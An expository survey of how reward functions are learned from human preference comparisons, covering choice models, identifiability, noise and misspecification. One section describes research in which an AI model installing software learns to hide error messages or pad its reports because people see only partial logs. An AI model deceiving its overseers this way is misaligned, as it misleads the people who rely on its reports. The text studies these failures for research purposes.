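The partial return model fails the same test in three ways. The first arises when people always pick the fragment with the higher total reward. Suppose an agent can choose between a safe option with a reward of 0 and a gamble that wins a prize half the time and loses 10 otherwise. The agent should gamble if the prize is 11, which makes the gamble worth 0.5 on average, but not if the prize is 9, which makes it worth −0.5. People make the same choices with either prize, preferring a win to the safe option and the safe option to a loss, so even unlimited data cannot show whether the agent should gamble.

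Knox and colleagues explain this with a distinction from utility theory. Error-free choices between outcomes reveal the order of the rewards, but a decision about risk also depends on their sizes. People who follow the regret model judge the decision to gamble rather than its result, so they rate winning and losing fragments equally. They prefer both to the safe option if the prize is 11, and prefer the safe option if it is 9. Deterministic regret has the same weakness as partial return, because it includes luck in a fragment's score.

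The failure can occur without randomness. Suppose an agent can finish a task at once for a reward of −3, or take a two-step detour. If each detour step has a reward of −1, the total is −2 and the detour is better. If each step has a reward of −2, the total is −4 and finishing at once is better. In both cases, people comparing one-step fragments prefer either step of the detour to the immediate finish.

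The second failure persists even when people make mistakes. Adding a constant $c$ to every reward raises the total of every $T$-step fragment by $cT$, so the difference between two such fragments stays the same. In the corridor, whether the reward is −1 or +1 per step, the model predicts a 50 per cent chance of choosing either fragment in every pair of two-step fragments. Only the −1 reward sends the agent to the goal. When Knox and colleagues tested the partial return model on grid tasks that end at a goal, it performed catastrophically unless they corrected for this, with both simulated and human choices. They suggest that this may partly explain why researchers often force every run of a task to last equally long.

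Fragments that end early can reveal the constant, as in the delivery game. A constant is harmless if it is added only once per run. Shi and colleagues assign a reward to each whole episode and can learn that reward only up to an added constant, but the constant shifts every episode's reward equally.

The third failure is that, under partial return, choices between one-step fragments don't reveal the discount factor. Suppose an agent can collect 2 now and stop, or wait and collect 3 on the next step. With a discount factor of 0.9, waiting is worth 2.7, so the agent should wait. With a discount factor of 0.5, waiting is worth only 1.5, so the agent should collect 2 now. Partial return never discounts the first reward in a fragment, so one-step comparisons can reveal the rewards of 2, 0 and 3 but fit both discount factors equally well. People who judge by regret would choose waiting if the discount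 factor were 0.9 and collecting 2 if it were 0.5. Partial return can reveal the discount factor from two-step fragments, since the total for waiting and then collecting is three times the discount factor.

### What bootstrapped return leaves open

Adding the value of the last state does not remove the problem with constants. For a fragment with $T$ steps,

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\big[r(s_t,a_t)+c\big]+V(s_T)=\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}r(s_t,a_t)+V(s_T)\right]+cT$$

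so the constant cancels whenever both fragments have the same length. In the first corridor pair, 2-3-4 scores −2 and 2-1-0 scores −6 if each step costs 1. If each step earns 1 and the values stay the same, the scores are 2 and −2. The lead is 4 either way, so the program cannot tell a cost per step from a bonus per step.

The second version is odd because it gives cell 0 a value of −4 although the agent earns 1 on every step. A program that required the values to follow from the rewards would reject it. This version is possible because the model allows the program to fit any values, so that it can learn from people with mistaken beliefs.

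Comparing fragments of unequal length solves the problem. If each step has a reward of −1, people usually choose the path 2-3 over 2-1-2-3, which takes two extra steps to reach the same cell. If each step has a reward of +1, they choose 2-3 only 12 per cent of the time.

Another ambiguity arises when both fragments in every pair start in the same state. Take any potential $\Phi$, add $\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ to the reward for each move from $s$ to $s'$, and subtract $\Phi(s)$ from the value of each state. The added rewards sum to $\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$, and the change to the final value removes $\Phi(s_T)$. The new score is therefore

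$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t,a_t)+V(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

The last term is the same for both fragments, so the choices do not change. This is potential-based shaping, which does not change the optimal policies if the potential is zero where the task ends. The program can ensure this by fixing the value of the goal at 0.

If the potential equals the corridor's optimal values, the new values are all 0 and the bootstrapped return becomes the regret model. The two models make the same predictions for every pair whose fragments share a start, but not for the second corridor pair, whose fragments start in different cells. Pairs with different starts can therefore rule out this kind of shaping, although an agent in the corridor would act the same way if its reward were learned without them.

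### Fragments of any length

Under Marklund and Van Roy's Alignment Theorem, a reward function that fits people's choices also ranks whole futures as they do. The problem of the constant doesn't arise because the theorem concerns tasks that never end, and a constant changes the best behaviour only if the agent can stop receiving it. Suppose the corridor agent stays at the goal forever with a reward of 0 per step, and the program adds 2 to every reward, including that one. The agent now earns 1 per step on the way and 2 per step at the goal, so it still does best by hurrying.

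The theorem also allows fragments of any length, which determines the constant. Adding a loop that returns to a fragment's final state improves the fragment only if the loop earns more per step than the person expects on average in the long run. If the person expects 0.5 per step, every learned reward is 0.5 below the true one. An engineer who used these rewards in a task that ends could give the agent a reason to finish too early.

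Longer fragments can also reveal whether the gamble is worth taking, even if people never make mistakes. A person can compare a fragment with one win and one loss to a fragment that takes the safe option twice. The first totals 1 if the prize is 11 and −1 if it is 9, so the person chooses it only if the gamble is worth taking. The long mixed fragments in Marklund and Van Roy's proof work the same way. Both approaches can require people to judge fragments that could never occur, as happens here if the task ends after one gamble.

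Skalse and colleagues judge partial return much more favourably than Knox and colleagues do. They assume that people follow the logit model, that the program knows the discount factor, and that people compare possible fragments of every length, including empty ones. Comparing a single step with an empty fragment reveals whether the step has a positive or negative reward. In the corridor, where each step has a reward of −1, people would choose the step with probability 0.27. The table shows what the program cannot determine under several versions of these assumptions.

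| What people compare by total reward | Mistakes | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| All possible fragments | Logit | Only the rewards of impossible moves |
| Whole runs from a starting state | Logit | Shaping with the same potential in every starting state, and the rewards of moves the agent can never reach |
| All possible fragments | None | The scale of the rewards and, in some tasks, everything except their order and which are zero |
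| Lotteries over whole runs | None | The scale, plus the same shaping and unreachable moves as for whole runs |

The data in the first, second and last rows are enough to find the optimal policies for the original task. The data in the third row are not, for the reason the gamble illustrates. In the last row, people compare risks directly, so their answers reveal the sizes of the rewards even if they make no mistakes.

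Regret is less informative if the task later changes. In the gamble, people who judge by regret respond only to its average payoff. A prize of 11 with a loss of 10 leads to the same choices as a prize of 1 with no loss, because both average 0.5. If the chance of winning then falls to one in four, the first gamble averages −4.75 and the second 0.25, so the agent should refuse the first and accept the second. Skalse and colleagues prove a general version for rewards that depend on where a move leads. Any data that can be calculated from action values alone is compatible with any average reward for an action whose outcome probabilities have changed.

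### How mistakes reveal the size of rewards

Under the logit model, people who make mistakes can reveal more than people who don't, because the frequency of mistakes measures the difference between two scores. Suppose people judge by partial return and choose between winning and the safe option. They choose the safe option about 123 times in a million when the prize is 9 and about 17 times in a million when it is 11, so telling the two prizes apart would take tens of thousands of answers. If all the rewards were ten times smaller, people would choose winning 71 per cent of the time for the smaller prize and 75 per cent for the larger one, and a few thousand answers would usually be enough.

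These measurements depend on the exact form of the noise, as Skalse and colleagues stress. Suppose a person assigns 100 to winning a gamble, −1 to losing it and 0 to refusing it. They follow the logit model 90 per cent of the time and answer at random otherwise, as Christiano and colleagues allowed for in 2017. They choose winning over refusing 95 per cent of the time and refusing over losing 71 per cent of the time. A program that compares each outcome only with refusing, and assumes that every answer follows the logit model, infers rewards of 2.9 and −0.9. An agent using these rewards will refuse the gamble unless the chance of winning is above 23 per cent, although the person would want it to accept whenever the chance is above 1 per cent. More data would not help, because the random answers limit how large any reward can appear.

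The Alignment Theorem does not depend on the logit model. Marklund and Van Roy show that a program can learn what people want if they choose their preferred fragment more than half the time, but the program may then need the very long fragments used in the proof.

### When some answers are more careful than others

The logit model (the Luce-Shepard rule for two options) often includes a rationality coefficient $\beta$, which is the inverse of the temperature mentioned earlier:

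$$P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2)=\frac{1}{1+\exp\left(-\beta\left[g(\sigma_1)-g(\sigma_2)\right]\right)}$$

At $\beta = 0$, people choose at random, and as $\beta$ grows, they pick the higher-scoring fragment more reliably. Choices depend only on the product of $\beta$ and the scores, so with unlimited data, assuming the wrong $\beta$ does no harm if the true $\beta$ is constant.

The problem arises when the coefficient varies between pairs. Suppose two pairs of clips both have a true difference of 1, but people find the first pair easier to judge, so the coefficient is 2 for the first pair and 0.5 for the second. They choose the better clip 88 per cent of the time in the first pair and 62 per cent in the second. A program that assumes the same coefficient for both pairs will estimate that the first difference is four times as large as the second.

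In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) propose measuring the coefficient separately for each type of feedback, such as comparing trajectories, demonstrating a task or stopping a robot partway. They first ask people to give feedback according to a known reward function and find the coefficient that best explains the answers. They then use that coefficient to learn an unknown reward function.

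Ghosal and colleagues tested this on simulated people in grid tasks, using 20 answers for calibration and 5 for learning the reward. When the simulated people made many mistakes, calibration worked much better than assuming a coefficient of 1, and nearly as well as knowing the true value. They report that calibration also improved learning from people with systematic biases, which the logit model does not describe.

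They found that setting the coefficient too high is worse than setting it too low. If people never make mistakes, the true reward function is always among those that fit best, whatever coefficient the program assumes. If someone makes a mistake, the probability of that answer under the true reward function falls exponentially as the assumed coefficient rises. For example, if someone picks a trajectory that is worse by 2, the true reward function gives that answer a probability of 0.12 with a coefficient of 1, but only 0.0025 with a coefficient of 3. The program then looks for another reward function that explains the mistake. This matters most when the program has few answers to learn from. The program in these tests chose from only 1,000 candidate reward functions, which presumably left little room to correct a wrong coefficient by rescaling the reward function.

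### When different people answer

A group's answers can look inconsistent even if each member is consistent. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) imagine a company that trains a college admissions chatbot on its customers' choices. Most customers have high incomes and prefer other content to information about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college. The chatbot therefore learns to mention the grant less often, which greatly harms the students who need it.

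Suppose 20 per cent of customers have low incomes and value the information at 10, while the rest value it at −1 and everyone values the other content at 0. The information is worth 1.2 on average, but only 20 per cent of choices favour it, so the logit model assigns it a reward of ln(0.2/0.8), or about −1.4. If the low-income group valued the information at only 2, its average worth would be −0.4, but the choices would be the same. The same problem arose with the gamble, where values varied by luck rather than between people. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method that learns only from such pooled comparisons can always rank options by their average worth.

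They also prove what the logit model learns from pooled choices. If $p(a,b)$ is the share of people who choose $a$ over $b$, and $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of all options, the Borda count of $a$ is its average share against every option:

$$BC(a)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{b\in\mathcal{A}}p(a,b)$$

If the program compares all pairs equally often and gives each option its own score, the learned scores rank options by Borda count. This is because the loss is lowest when each option's predicted average share of wins matches its observed one, apart from a small correction that keeps the scores finite and doesn't affect the ranking. Options with higher scores have higher predicted shares, so they also have higher observed shares. The result is exact when each option has its own score, but a reward function summed over a fragment's steps may not be able to match every average.

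The Borda count can rank safe options above better ones. In one simulation, the options were numbers between 0 and 1. Everyone valued an option below 0.8 at its own number, but for options from 0.8 upward, half the choices came from people who valued it at twice its number and half from people who valued it at 0. The average value therefore rose steadily up to the option at 1. The Borda count is highest just below 0.8, where an option wins about 90 per cent of comparisons, while the option at 1 wins only 55 per cent. The scores the program learned closely followed the Borda count. Siththaranjan and colleagues then tried a program that fits a range of possible scores to each option, and it correctly gave wide ranges to the options above 0.8. A designer could use these ranges to find the questions that divide people.

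Pooling does less harm if people disagree in similar ways about every option. If each option's deviations from its average worth are independent and follow the same distribution, and that distribution meets a mild condition on its shape, the learned ranking matches the ranking by average worth.

Recording who gave each answer lets a program fit a reward function for each person, but the program still cannot compare how strongly different people feel. Choices reveal only the product of a person's rationality and reward, so a careful person with mild preferences can look the same as a careless person with strong ones. To average their rewards, the designer has to assume something about how reliably each person chooses.

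Shi and colleagues assume that there is one correct set of preferences and that each source of answers differs from it by a limited amount. Let $\omega$ be the most that each source's choice probabilities can differ from the correct ones, in total, over $K$ episodes. With $M$ sources, their method keeps the total reward lost during training to roughly $\sqrt{K/M}+\omega$, ignoring constants and logarithms. Adding sources reduces the first term, which comes from random mistakes, but not the second. They construct a case in which a program that treats every source as correct loses at least about $\omega\sqrt{K}$, or $K$ if that is smaller. With 10,000 episodes, 4 sources and $\omega=20$, the first formula gives 70 and the second gives 2,000.

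## What is learned when the model or the human's beliefs are wrong

The results above assume that the program knows how people choose. In practice, a designer has to pick a choice model without knowing whether people follow it, and people may misunderstand the agent's environment. Marklund and Van Roy study cases where a person chooses by one model and the program assumes another. They assume that the program can learn from unlimited choices by the person and, where it needs them, has the true transition probabilities. The table shows whether the learned reward function is then guaranteed to be aligned, meaning that it ranks courses of behaviour as the person does.

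| How the person chooses | Program assumes partial return | Program assumes regret | Program assumes bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|
| By partial return | Yes | No | Yes |
| By regret, with correct beliefs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| By regret, with false beliefs | No | No | No |
| By bootstrapped return | No | No | Yes |

The original table has nine cells. Regret has two rows here because it is the only choice model for which the answer depends on whether the person's beliefs are correct. A "no" means that the program can fail even with unlimited data. A "yes" for regret is weaker than the others because it holds only while the environment keeps working as it does now.

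### People who add up rewards

As explained earlier, a program that assumes bootstrapped return can learn from these people by setting every value to 0, but a program that assumes regret cannot do this. Marklund and Van Roy show this with a task in which an agent can stay in its current state or move between a good state and a bad one. Staying in the good state gives a small negative reward, say −0.1, and leaving it gives 0. Both actions in the bad state give −1. The agent should stay in the good state, because leaving avoids the −0.1 now but leads to a reward of −1 on the next step.

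Someone who judges one-step fragments by partial return ignores the next step, so they choose leaving over staying 52 per cent of the time. A program that uses the regret model interprets these choices as if they already accounted for the consequences. If it compares only the two actions in the good state, it assigns an advantage of 0 to leaving and −0.1 to staying. The agent then moves to the bad state.

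Marklund and Van Roy claim that the program also ranks leaving above staying when it samples fragments from both states uniformly. This does not follow if the penalty for staying is only 0.1, because people also prefer both actions in the good state to both actions in the bad one. Those preferences raise the estimates for the good state, but no optimal advantage can be above 0, so the best fit gives staying and leaving an advantage of 0 each. The agent still has no reason to stay, so the "no" in the table is correct.

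### People who judge by regret

Someone who judges by regret makes the same choices as someone who adds up rewards that equal the optimal advantages. A program that assumes partial return therefore learns the optimal advantages as rewards. A program that assumes bootstrapped return learns the same rewards and gives every state a value of 0. As the earlier example of shaping showed, these rewards still lead the corridor agent to the goal.

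Marklund and Van Roy prove that this works in general. Let $A$ be the advantages relative to some policy $\bar\pi$. For every policy $\pi$,

$$V^{\pi}_{r}(s) - V^{\pi}_{A}(s) = V^{\bar\pi}_{r}(s)$$

where the subscript shows which numbers serve as rewards. The right-hand side does not depend on $\pi$, so replacing rewards with advantages changes the value of every policy by the same amount and preserves their ranking. The policy $\bar\pi$ need not be optimal. People can therefore compare the agent with a mediocre way of acting, although a program that assumes advantages has to know which one they have in mind.

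The ranking can change if the environment does. Suppose someone builds a door in the corridor's left wall, leading from cell 0 straight to the goal. The learned rewards in cell 0 are still −1 for moving left and 0 for moving right, so the agent walks four steps right to the goal even though one step left would now reach it.

The opposite mistake occurs when a person believes in a door that does not exist. They think that moving left from cell 0 reaches the goal, so they judge the agent by these numbers:

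| | Cell 0 | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believed value | −1 | −2 | −2 | −1 |
| Believed advantage of moving left | 0 | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| Believed advantage of moving right | −2 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

A program that assumes people choose by regret searches for rewards that produce these advantages in the real corridor. Under the rewards it finds, moving left from cell 0 is optimal. But that move leaves the agent in cell 0, so the agent pushes against the wall forever. The advantages fit only if each push has a reward of 0, so the program also infers that the person does not mind the wasted time.

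A program that assumes partial return takes the advantages in the table as rewards, and its agent behaves the same way. From cell 0, pushing gives a total reward of 0, while walking to the goal gives −2 − 1 = −3. An agent that starts in cell 1 moves left and begins pushing too. Only agents that start in cell 2 or 3 reach the goal.

Assuming that people choose by bootstrapped return does not help, although that model allows for false beliefs. A person who judges by regret finds no fault with either one push or two, so they choose each half the time. Both fragments end in cell 0, so the value of the last state cancels, and the program has to give the extra push a reward of 0 to match these choices.

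Even if the program's model included the imaginary door, the program could not determine the person's reward function from their choices. In the corridor as the person imagines it, a reward of −1 per step produces the advantages in the table, but so does a reward function made up of those advantages. Both fit all the person's choices, but only the first leads a real agent to the goal.

These failures depend on the person judging an action by where they think it leads. Deterministic regret instead uses the state that the fragment shows. If the person sees that the agent is still in cell 0 after moving left, they give the push a score of −1, because the agent has spent a step and got nowhere. In general, each step then scores

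$$r(s,a) + V(s') - V(s)$$

which is potential-based shaping with the believed values as the potential. The goal has a value of 0, so a program that learns these scores as rewards will send the agent there even though other values are wrong. Marklund and Van Roy's table covers only the general form of regret.

### People who look ahead

Suppose the person who believes in the door chooses by bootstrapped return. One push scores −1 − 1 = −2 and two pushes score −2 − 1 = −3, so they choose the single push 73 per cent of the time. Both fragments end in cell 0, so the program attributes the difference to the extra push and learns a reward of −1 for it. It can learn the rewards for the other steps by comparing fragments of different lengths that end in the same cell.

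The false belief affects only the values, which the program discards before it trains the agent on a reward of −1 per step. The agent knows there is no door, so it walks right. Marklund and Van Roy simulated a larger version of this case, in which the person believed that the grid wrapped around.

A program that assumes partial return can account for the effects of the false belief only through the rewards it learns. In one-step fragments from cell 0, this person chooses the push over a move to the right 73 per cent of the time, because they would rather be in cell 0 than in cell 1. The program therefore assigns the push a reward 1 higher than the move to the right.

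Correct beliefs do not prevent this kind of error, because the result also depends on which pairs the designer shows. Marklund and Van Roy consider two actions, A and B, in the same state, with rewards of 0 and 0.5. Either action can lead to a state worth 1 or −1. If A leads to the better state and B to the worse, A scores 1 and B scores −0.5, so people choose A 82 per cent of the time. If the outcomes are reversed, people choose B 92 per cent of the time.

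A program that assumes partial return ignores the endings and fits a single difference in reward to all the choices. If the two kinds of pair are equally common, the human chooses B in 55 per cent of the comparisons and the program ranks the actions correctly. If A ends well in more than about 57 per cent of the pairs, the human chooses A in most comparisons and the program wrongly gives A the higher reward. More data of the same kind would not correct this mistake. When the values are much larger than the rewards, even a slight imbalance between the two kinds of pair is enough to cause it.

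The choice of pairs can also mislead a program that assumes regret. In the second corridor pair, people who look ahead and have accurate values usually choose 3-2-3 over 0-1-2. If this pair makes up most of the data, the program must assign more regret to 0-1-2 than to 3-2-3. Regret cannot be negative, so 0-1-2 must contain a mistake, and the program infers that the agent should have moved left from cell 0 or cell 1. Marklund and Van Roy use a simpler argument for this entry in their table. If people expect no further reward after a fragment, they choose by partial return, so the example with the good and bad states applies.

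### Whether goals can be separated from mistakes

The program could interpret the person who believes in the door because it assumed that the person chooses whatever they think is better. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, examine what can be learned without an assumption about how people turn goals into actions. They imagine a program that can already predict everything a person does and tries to explain this behaviour with a reward function and a planner. A planner is a rule, rational or not, that turns a reward function into actions. Any reward function can explain any behaviour, because there is always a planner that ignores the rewards and produces exactly those actions.

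One might hope that the simplest explanation is the right one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces both the planner and the reward function. By this measure, three absurd explanations are about as simple as any:

- The person wants nothing and acts from fixed habits.
- The person gets a reward of 1 for whatever they do, and always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
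- The person gets a reward of −1 for whatever they do, and always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

Each of these explanations takes only a little more code than a description of the behaviour itself. No explanation can be much shorter than that description, because every explanation has to reproduce the behaviour. A realistic explanation probably needs more code, since it must specify the strength of every bias. For example, irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann present the claim about realistic explanations as a conjecture, because nobody has formally defined one.

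Another of their results does not depend on the conjecture. Reversing both the reward function and the planner leaves the behaviour the same and makes the code hardly any longer, so we cannot tell from simplicity whether a person wants something or wants the opposite and is bad at getting it. The program also cannot avoid the risk by choosing a cautious policy, because for any policy there is some reward function under which it loses at least half as much as the worst policy could lose under any reward function.

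One reply, from Marklund and Van Roy, is that fragments show outcomes as well as actions. Two people in cell 0 might both keep moving left, one because they believe the door exists and the other because they enjoy pushing against walls. Both are rational given what they believe and want, and their choices between fragments can distinguish them. The one who believes in the door usually prefers one push to two, because the second push wastes time and leaves the agent in the same cell, while the one who enjoys pushing prefers two.

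This reply requires an assumption about how people choose, because choosing a fragment is itself an action. Someone with the opposite preferences who always chose the fragment they liked less could give the same answers as an ordinary person. Marklund and Van Roy's assumptions about how people choose exclude this person. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative, because observation alone cannot establish them, and hope that a few will be enough. The bootstrapped return model makes few assumptions about what people believe, but it fixes how they use their beliefs to choose. People who judge by regret use their beliefs differently, so the model can get their preferences wrong when those beliefs are false.

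### Learning what people believe

A program can also try to learn people's beliefs along with their goals. Gong and Zhang (2020), in *What Is It You Really Want of Me?*, consider people who rate a robot's behaviour and may misunderstand how the robot works. According to Marklund and Van Roy, the ratings in this model depend on how far the behaviour departs from what the person thinks is optimal, so they resemble regret. Gong and Zhang's program infers one probability distribution over the person's reward function and another over their beliefs about the robot. They tested it in simulation and with people who had misjudged a robot from its appearance. They report that it recovered people's true preferences, while earlier methods could misinterpret them completely.

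The imaginary door example shows that such a method cannot succeed for every reward function, because two different reward functions fitted the same judgements even when the program was given the person's beliefs. The method needs some restriction on the rewards. In the corridor, assuming that every step has the same penalty would be enough.

*Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) describes a program that first learns how a person thinks their actions affect the world, then uses this to interpret the person's demonstrations. In simulations, a standard method failed to learn the right rewards from misguided demonstrations, but succeeded when it took the learned beliefs into account.

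*Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning* (Shaheen, West and Zhang, 2026) provides evidence that the problem affects real feedback. It reports that people's feedback can reflect what they believe about the environment as well as what they want, and that standard methods can mistake a misconception for a preference.

Small misconceptions may do little damage. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) describes simulated demonstrators who underestimated how often their moves would go astray, or who cared too little about the future. The error in the learned rewards was small when the demonstrators behaved almost as the program's model of them predicted, and it grew as their behaviour diverged from the model. This divergence predicted the error better than the size of the false belief did. By that standard, the belief in the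 door is serious, because it changes which action seems best in two of the corridor's four cells.

### When people see only part of what happened

The person who believes in the door sees every move and is wrong only about what an action leads to. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies people who do not see everything the agent did. In one example, an AI assistant installs software and the person reads a log of its work. The assistant can hide error messages, so if the log does not mention a program, the person cannot tell whether the assistant failed to install it or never tried.

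The person forms a belief $B(\vec s \mid \vec o)$, which is the probability that the events $\vec s$ took place given the observations $\vec o$. If $G(\vec s)$ is the total reward for those events, the person scores what they see by

$$g(\vec o) = \sum_{\vec s} B(\vec s \mid \vec o)\, G(\vec s)$$

and chooses by the logit model. Showing fragments that end in the same state does not solve this problem, because the person is unsure about the rewards within the fragment.

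A program that assumes people see everything will learn how good the events look, and will train the agent to look good. Let $J$ be a policy's true expected return and $J_{\text{obs}}$ the return people would estimate on average. Let $E^+$ be the average amount by which they overestimate it and $E^-$ the average amount by which they underestimate it. Then

$$J_{\text{obs}} = J + E^+ - E^-$$

Suppose the policy that looks best has a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ but a lower $J$ than the policy that is actually best. Then it must have a higher $E^+$, a lower $E^-$, or both. Lang and colleagues call the increase in overestimation deceptive inflation and the decrease in underestimation overjustification. They prove that at least one must occur in this case if each state always produces the same observation.

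The installation task can produce either problem. If people are not suspicious enough when the log shows nothing, the assistant learns to hide its errors. In another version, the log shows nothing after a successful installation, but a sceptical person thinks the assistant skipped the job. The assistant then learns to print long reports that the person would rather not read.

Even when we know exactly what people believe, their choices may not determine the reward function. Suppose a successful installation looks the same to people whether or not the assistant switched off the error messages, and they think both cases are equally likely. If they value an ordinary success at 6 and a success with the messages off at 2, their choices depend only on the average, which is 4. Values of −92 and 100 have the same average and would fit the choices equally well, but an agent trained on them would switch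 the messages off.

Lang and colleagues tested four versions of these tasks with a simulated person. Standard learning never found the best policy. A program given the person's beliefs found it in three versions, but they attribute one of these successes to luck because the choices left the rewards ambiguous. They also prove that, without such ambiguity, a small enough error in the program's model of the person's beliefs causes only a proportionally small error in the learned returns.

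The program itself may also be wrong about what happened. Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, assume that people choose by partial return and have correct beliefs about the hidden states. The program has to infer those states using an imperfect model of the world. If $N$ is the number of choices and $\varepsilon$ is the limit on the program's average belief error, the error in the learned reward is at most about

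$$\frac{C_1}{\sqrt{N}} + C_2\sqrt{\varepsilon}$$

when $\varepsilon$ is small, ignoring logarithms. Collecting four times as many choices halves the first term but does not reduce the second. To halve the second term, the program has to reduce its belief error to a quarter.

The constants can be very large. If the total reward in a fragment can range from −5 to 5, $C_1$ contains a factor of about 22,000. The formula shows which errors more data can reduce, but with constants this large it gives little idea of how many choices a designer would need in practice.

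The result also requires that the program's mistakes fade over time. Let $\kappa_P$ be the smallest overlap between the possible next states from any two states after the same action, and $\kappa_\Phi$ the smallest overlap between the observations from any two states. Both lie between 0 (no overlap) and 1 (identical), and the proof requires

$$\alpha = (1-\kappa_P)(4-3\kappa_\Phi) < 1$$

If $\alpha$ is 0.8, the expected belief error never exceeds five times the limit on the error a single step can add. The corridor does not meet the condition, because moving right leads from cell 0 to cell 1 and from cell 1 to cell 2, so the overlap $\kappa_P$ is 0 and $\alpha$ is at least 1. Zolnouri and Cayci acknowledge that their condition can be too strict for tasks like this, where actions have nearly certain outcomes.

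## How much harm a wrong choice model does

The harm a wrong choice model does depends on how people actually choose. Suppose a program assumes that people add up the rewards they see in each partial trajectory. If they actually judge by regret, the agent can still behave optimally, but if they judge by where a partial trajectory leads, even a small distortion in the learned rewards can give the agent the lowest possible average reward.

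### People who judge by regret

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, study a program that assumes people choose by partial return when they actually choose by regret. The program learns the optimal advantages and treats them as rewards. Knox and colleagues give a short proof that an agent trained on the exact advantages still behaves optimally.

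No optimal advantage is above 0, so an agent that receives advantages as rewards can never collect more than 0 in total, and it gets exactly 0 by always taking a best action. Every state then has an optimal value of 0, so the action value under the new rewards is

$$Q^*_{A}(s,a) = A^*(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a) \cdot 0 = A^*(s,a)$$

The actions with the highest advantage are the best ones under both the new rewards and the person's own rewards. A program that uses the wrong discount factor still finds the right behaviour, because the discount factor only multiplies zeros.

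The agent also has less to learn, because its immediate reward already shows which action is best. Knox and colleagues tested this on 100 grid tasks with Q-learning, an algorithm that learns action values by trial and error. It learned faster from the advantages than from the true rewards, even when the advantages were estimated from 100,000 simulated choices. The training is still unnecessary, since the agent could pick the action with the highest advantage in each state.

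Knox and colleagues suggest that this may explain why the partial return model works so well in practice, even though they consider it a poor description of how people choose. The explanation holds only to the extent that people judge by regret.

### How estimation errors spoil the result

The proof requires the highest learned number in every state to be 0. A program that estimates advantages from choices may not achieve this because, as before, choices between fragments of equal length cannot reveal an added constant. Suppose the program learns the corridor's advantages plus 1.5. Moving right now earns 1.5, while moving left earns −0.5 from cells 1 to 3 and 0.5 from cell 0. An agent can then collect 0.5 per step forever by pushing against the left wall, so it has no reason to finish. An agent that picks the action with the highest number in each cell still walks to the goal.

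Knox and colleagues call a fragment that starts and ends in the same state a "loop". In a task without discounting or chance, an agent that maximises the learned rewards never finishes if some loop has a positive total reward, and always finishes if every loop has a negative total. Either behaviour can be a mistake, depending on whether the person wants the task to end.

They tested this on 90 grids of at most five cells by two. In 30 of them, the best behaviour was to keep moving forever. They varied the number of choices, the fragment length and whether the simulated people made mistakes, which gave 1,080 runs. Treating the learned numbers as rewards performed differently from simply picking the action with the highest number in only 75 runs. The total of the learned numbers around the best loop correctly predicted which method did better in 73 of those, and in the other two both methods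 were nearly optimal.

One remedy is to show people fragments that continue past the goal, where the agent stays for a fixed reward of 0. In the corridor, 3-4-4 and 2-3-4 are both flawless, so people who judge by regret choose each half the time. If the program has added 1.5 to every advantage, the fragments total 1.5 and 3, because the step spent at the goal still counts as 0. The program then predicts that people choose 2-3-4 82 per cent of the time, and it has to remove the constant to match their choices.

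In 30 randomly generated grids, this remedy moved the highest learned number in each state closer to 0, though not all the way, and worked better with more data. According to the paper's main text, the remedy helped agents that treated the numbers as rewards and had no noticeable effect on agents that picked the highest number directly. Two figure captions attribute the improvement to the second group instead, but they are probably wrong, because adding a constant to all the numbers cannot change which is highest.

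A program could also subtract the highest number in each state from all the numbers there. This removed every difference between the two methods in the 90 small grids, but Knox and colleagues advise against it because it is safe only if people judge by regret. If people instead judge by adding up rewards, the program correctly learns −1 for every move in the corridor. Subtracting the highest number then turns all the rewards into 0, so the agent gets the same total whether or not it reaches the goal.

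Simulated people who judged by regret made all the choices in these experiments. Knox and colleagues conclude that assuming the wrong choice model is not ruinous on average, but they warn against relying on the partial return model. Even with their remedy, the learned rewards often gave agents an arbitrary tendency to seek or avoid the end of the task.

### People who judge where a fragment leads

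Marklund and colleagues report a much more worrying result for people who choose by bootstrapped return. A program that assumes partial return can mistake the good outcomes a person expects after a fragment's last state for a reward in that state. It then rewards the agent for being in that state, whether or not anything good follows. Marklund and colleagues call this conflating reward and value.

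They study tasks that never end and judge a policy by its average reward per step. Let $V_*$ be the relative value, defined earlier, under the best policy. A learned reward function $\hat r$ conflates reward and value if there are numbers $c > 0$, $k$ and $0 < \beta \le 1$ for which

$$c\,\hat r(s) + k = (1-\beta)\,r(s) + \beta\,V_*(s)$$

The number $\beta$ measures how much the program conflates rewards with values. At $\beta = 1$, the program has learned the values instead of the rewards, and as $\beta$ approaches 0, the learned rewards approach the true ones. The numbers $c$ and $k$ allow for rescaling and added constants, which are harmless in tasks that never end.

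The example has three states: a common state with a reward of 0, a middle state with a reward of −1 and a goal with a large reward $M$. The agent can stay or try to move. Moving out of the common state succeeds with a small probability $\epsilon$, and moving out of the middle state always leads to the goal. From the goal, the agent returns to the common state.

With $M = 20$ and $\epsilon = 1/15$, an agent that always tries to move spends 15 steps on average in the common state, then one in the middle state and one at the goal. Each round lasts 17 steps on average and earns 19, so the average reward is 19/17, or about 1.12, which is the best possible. The worst possible average is −1, which an agent gets by going to the middle state and staying there.

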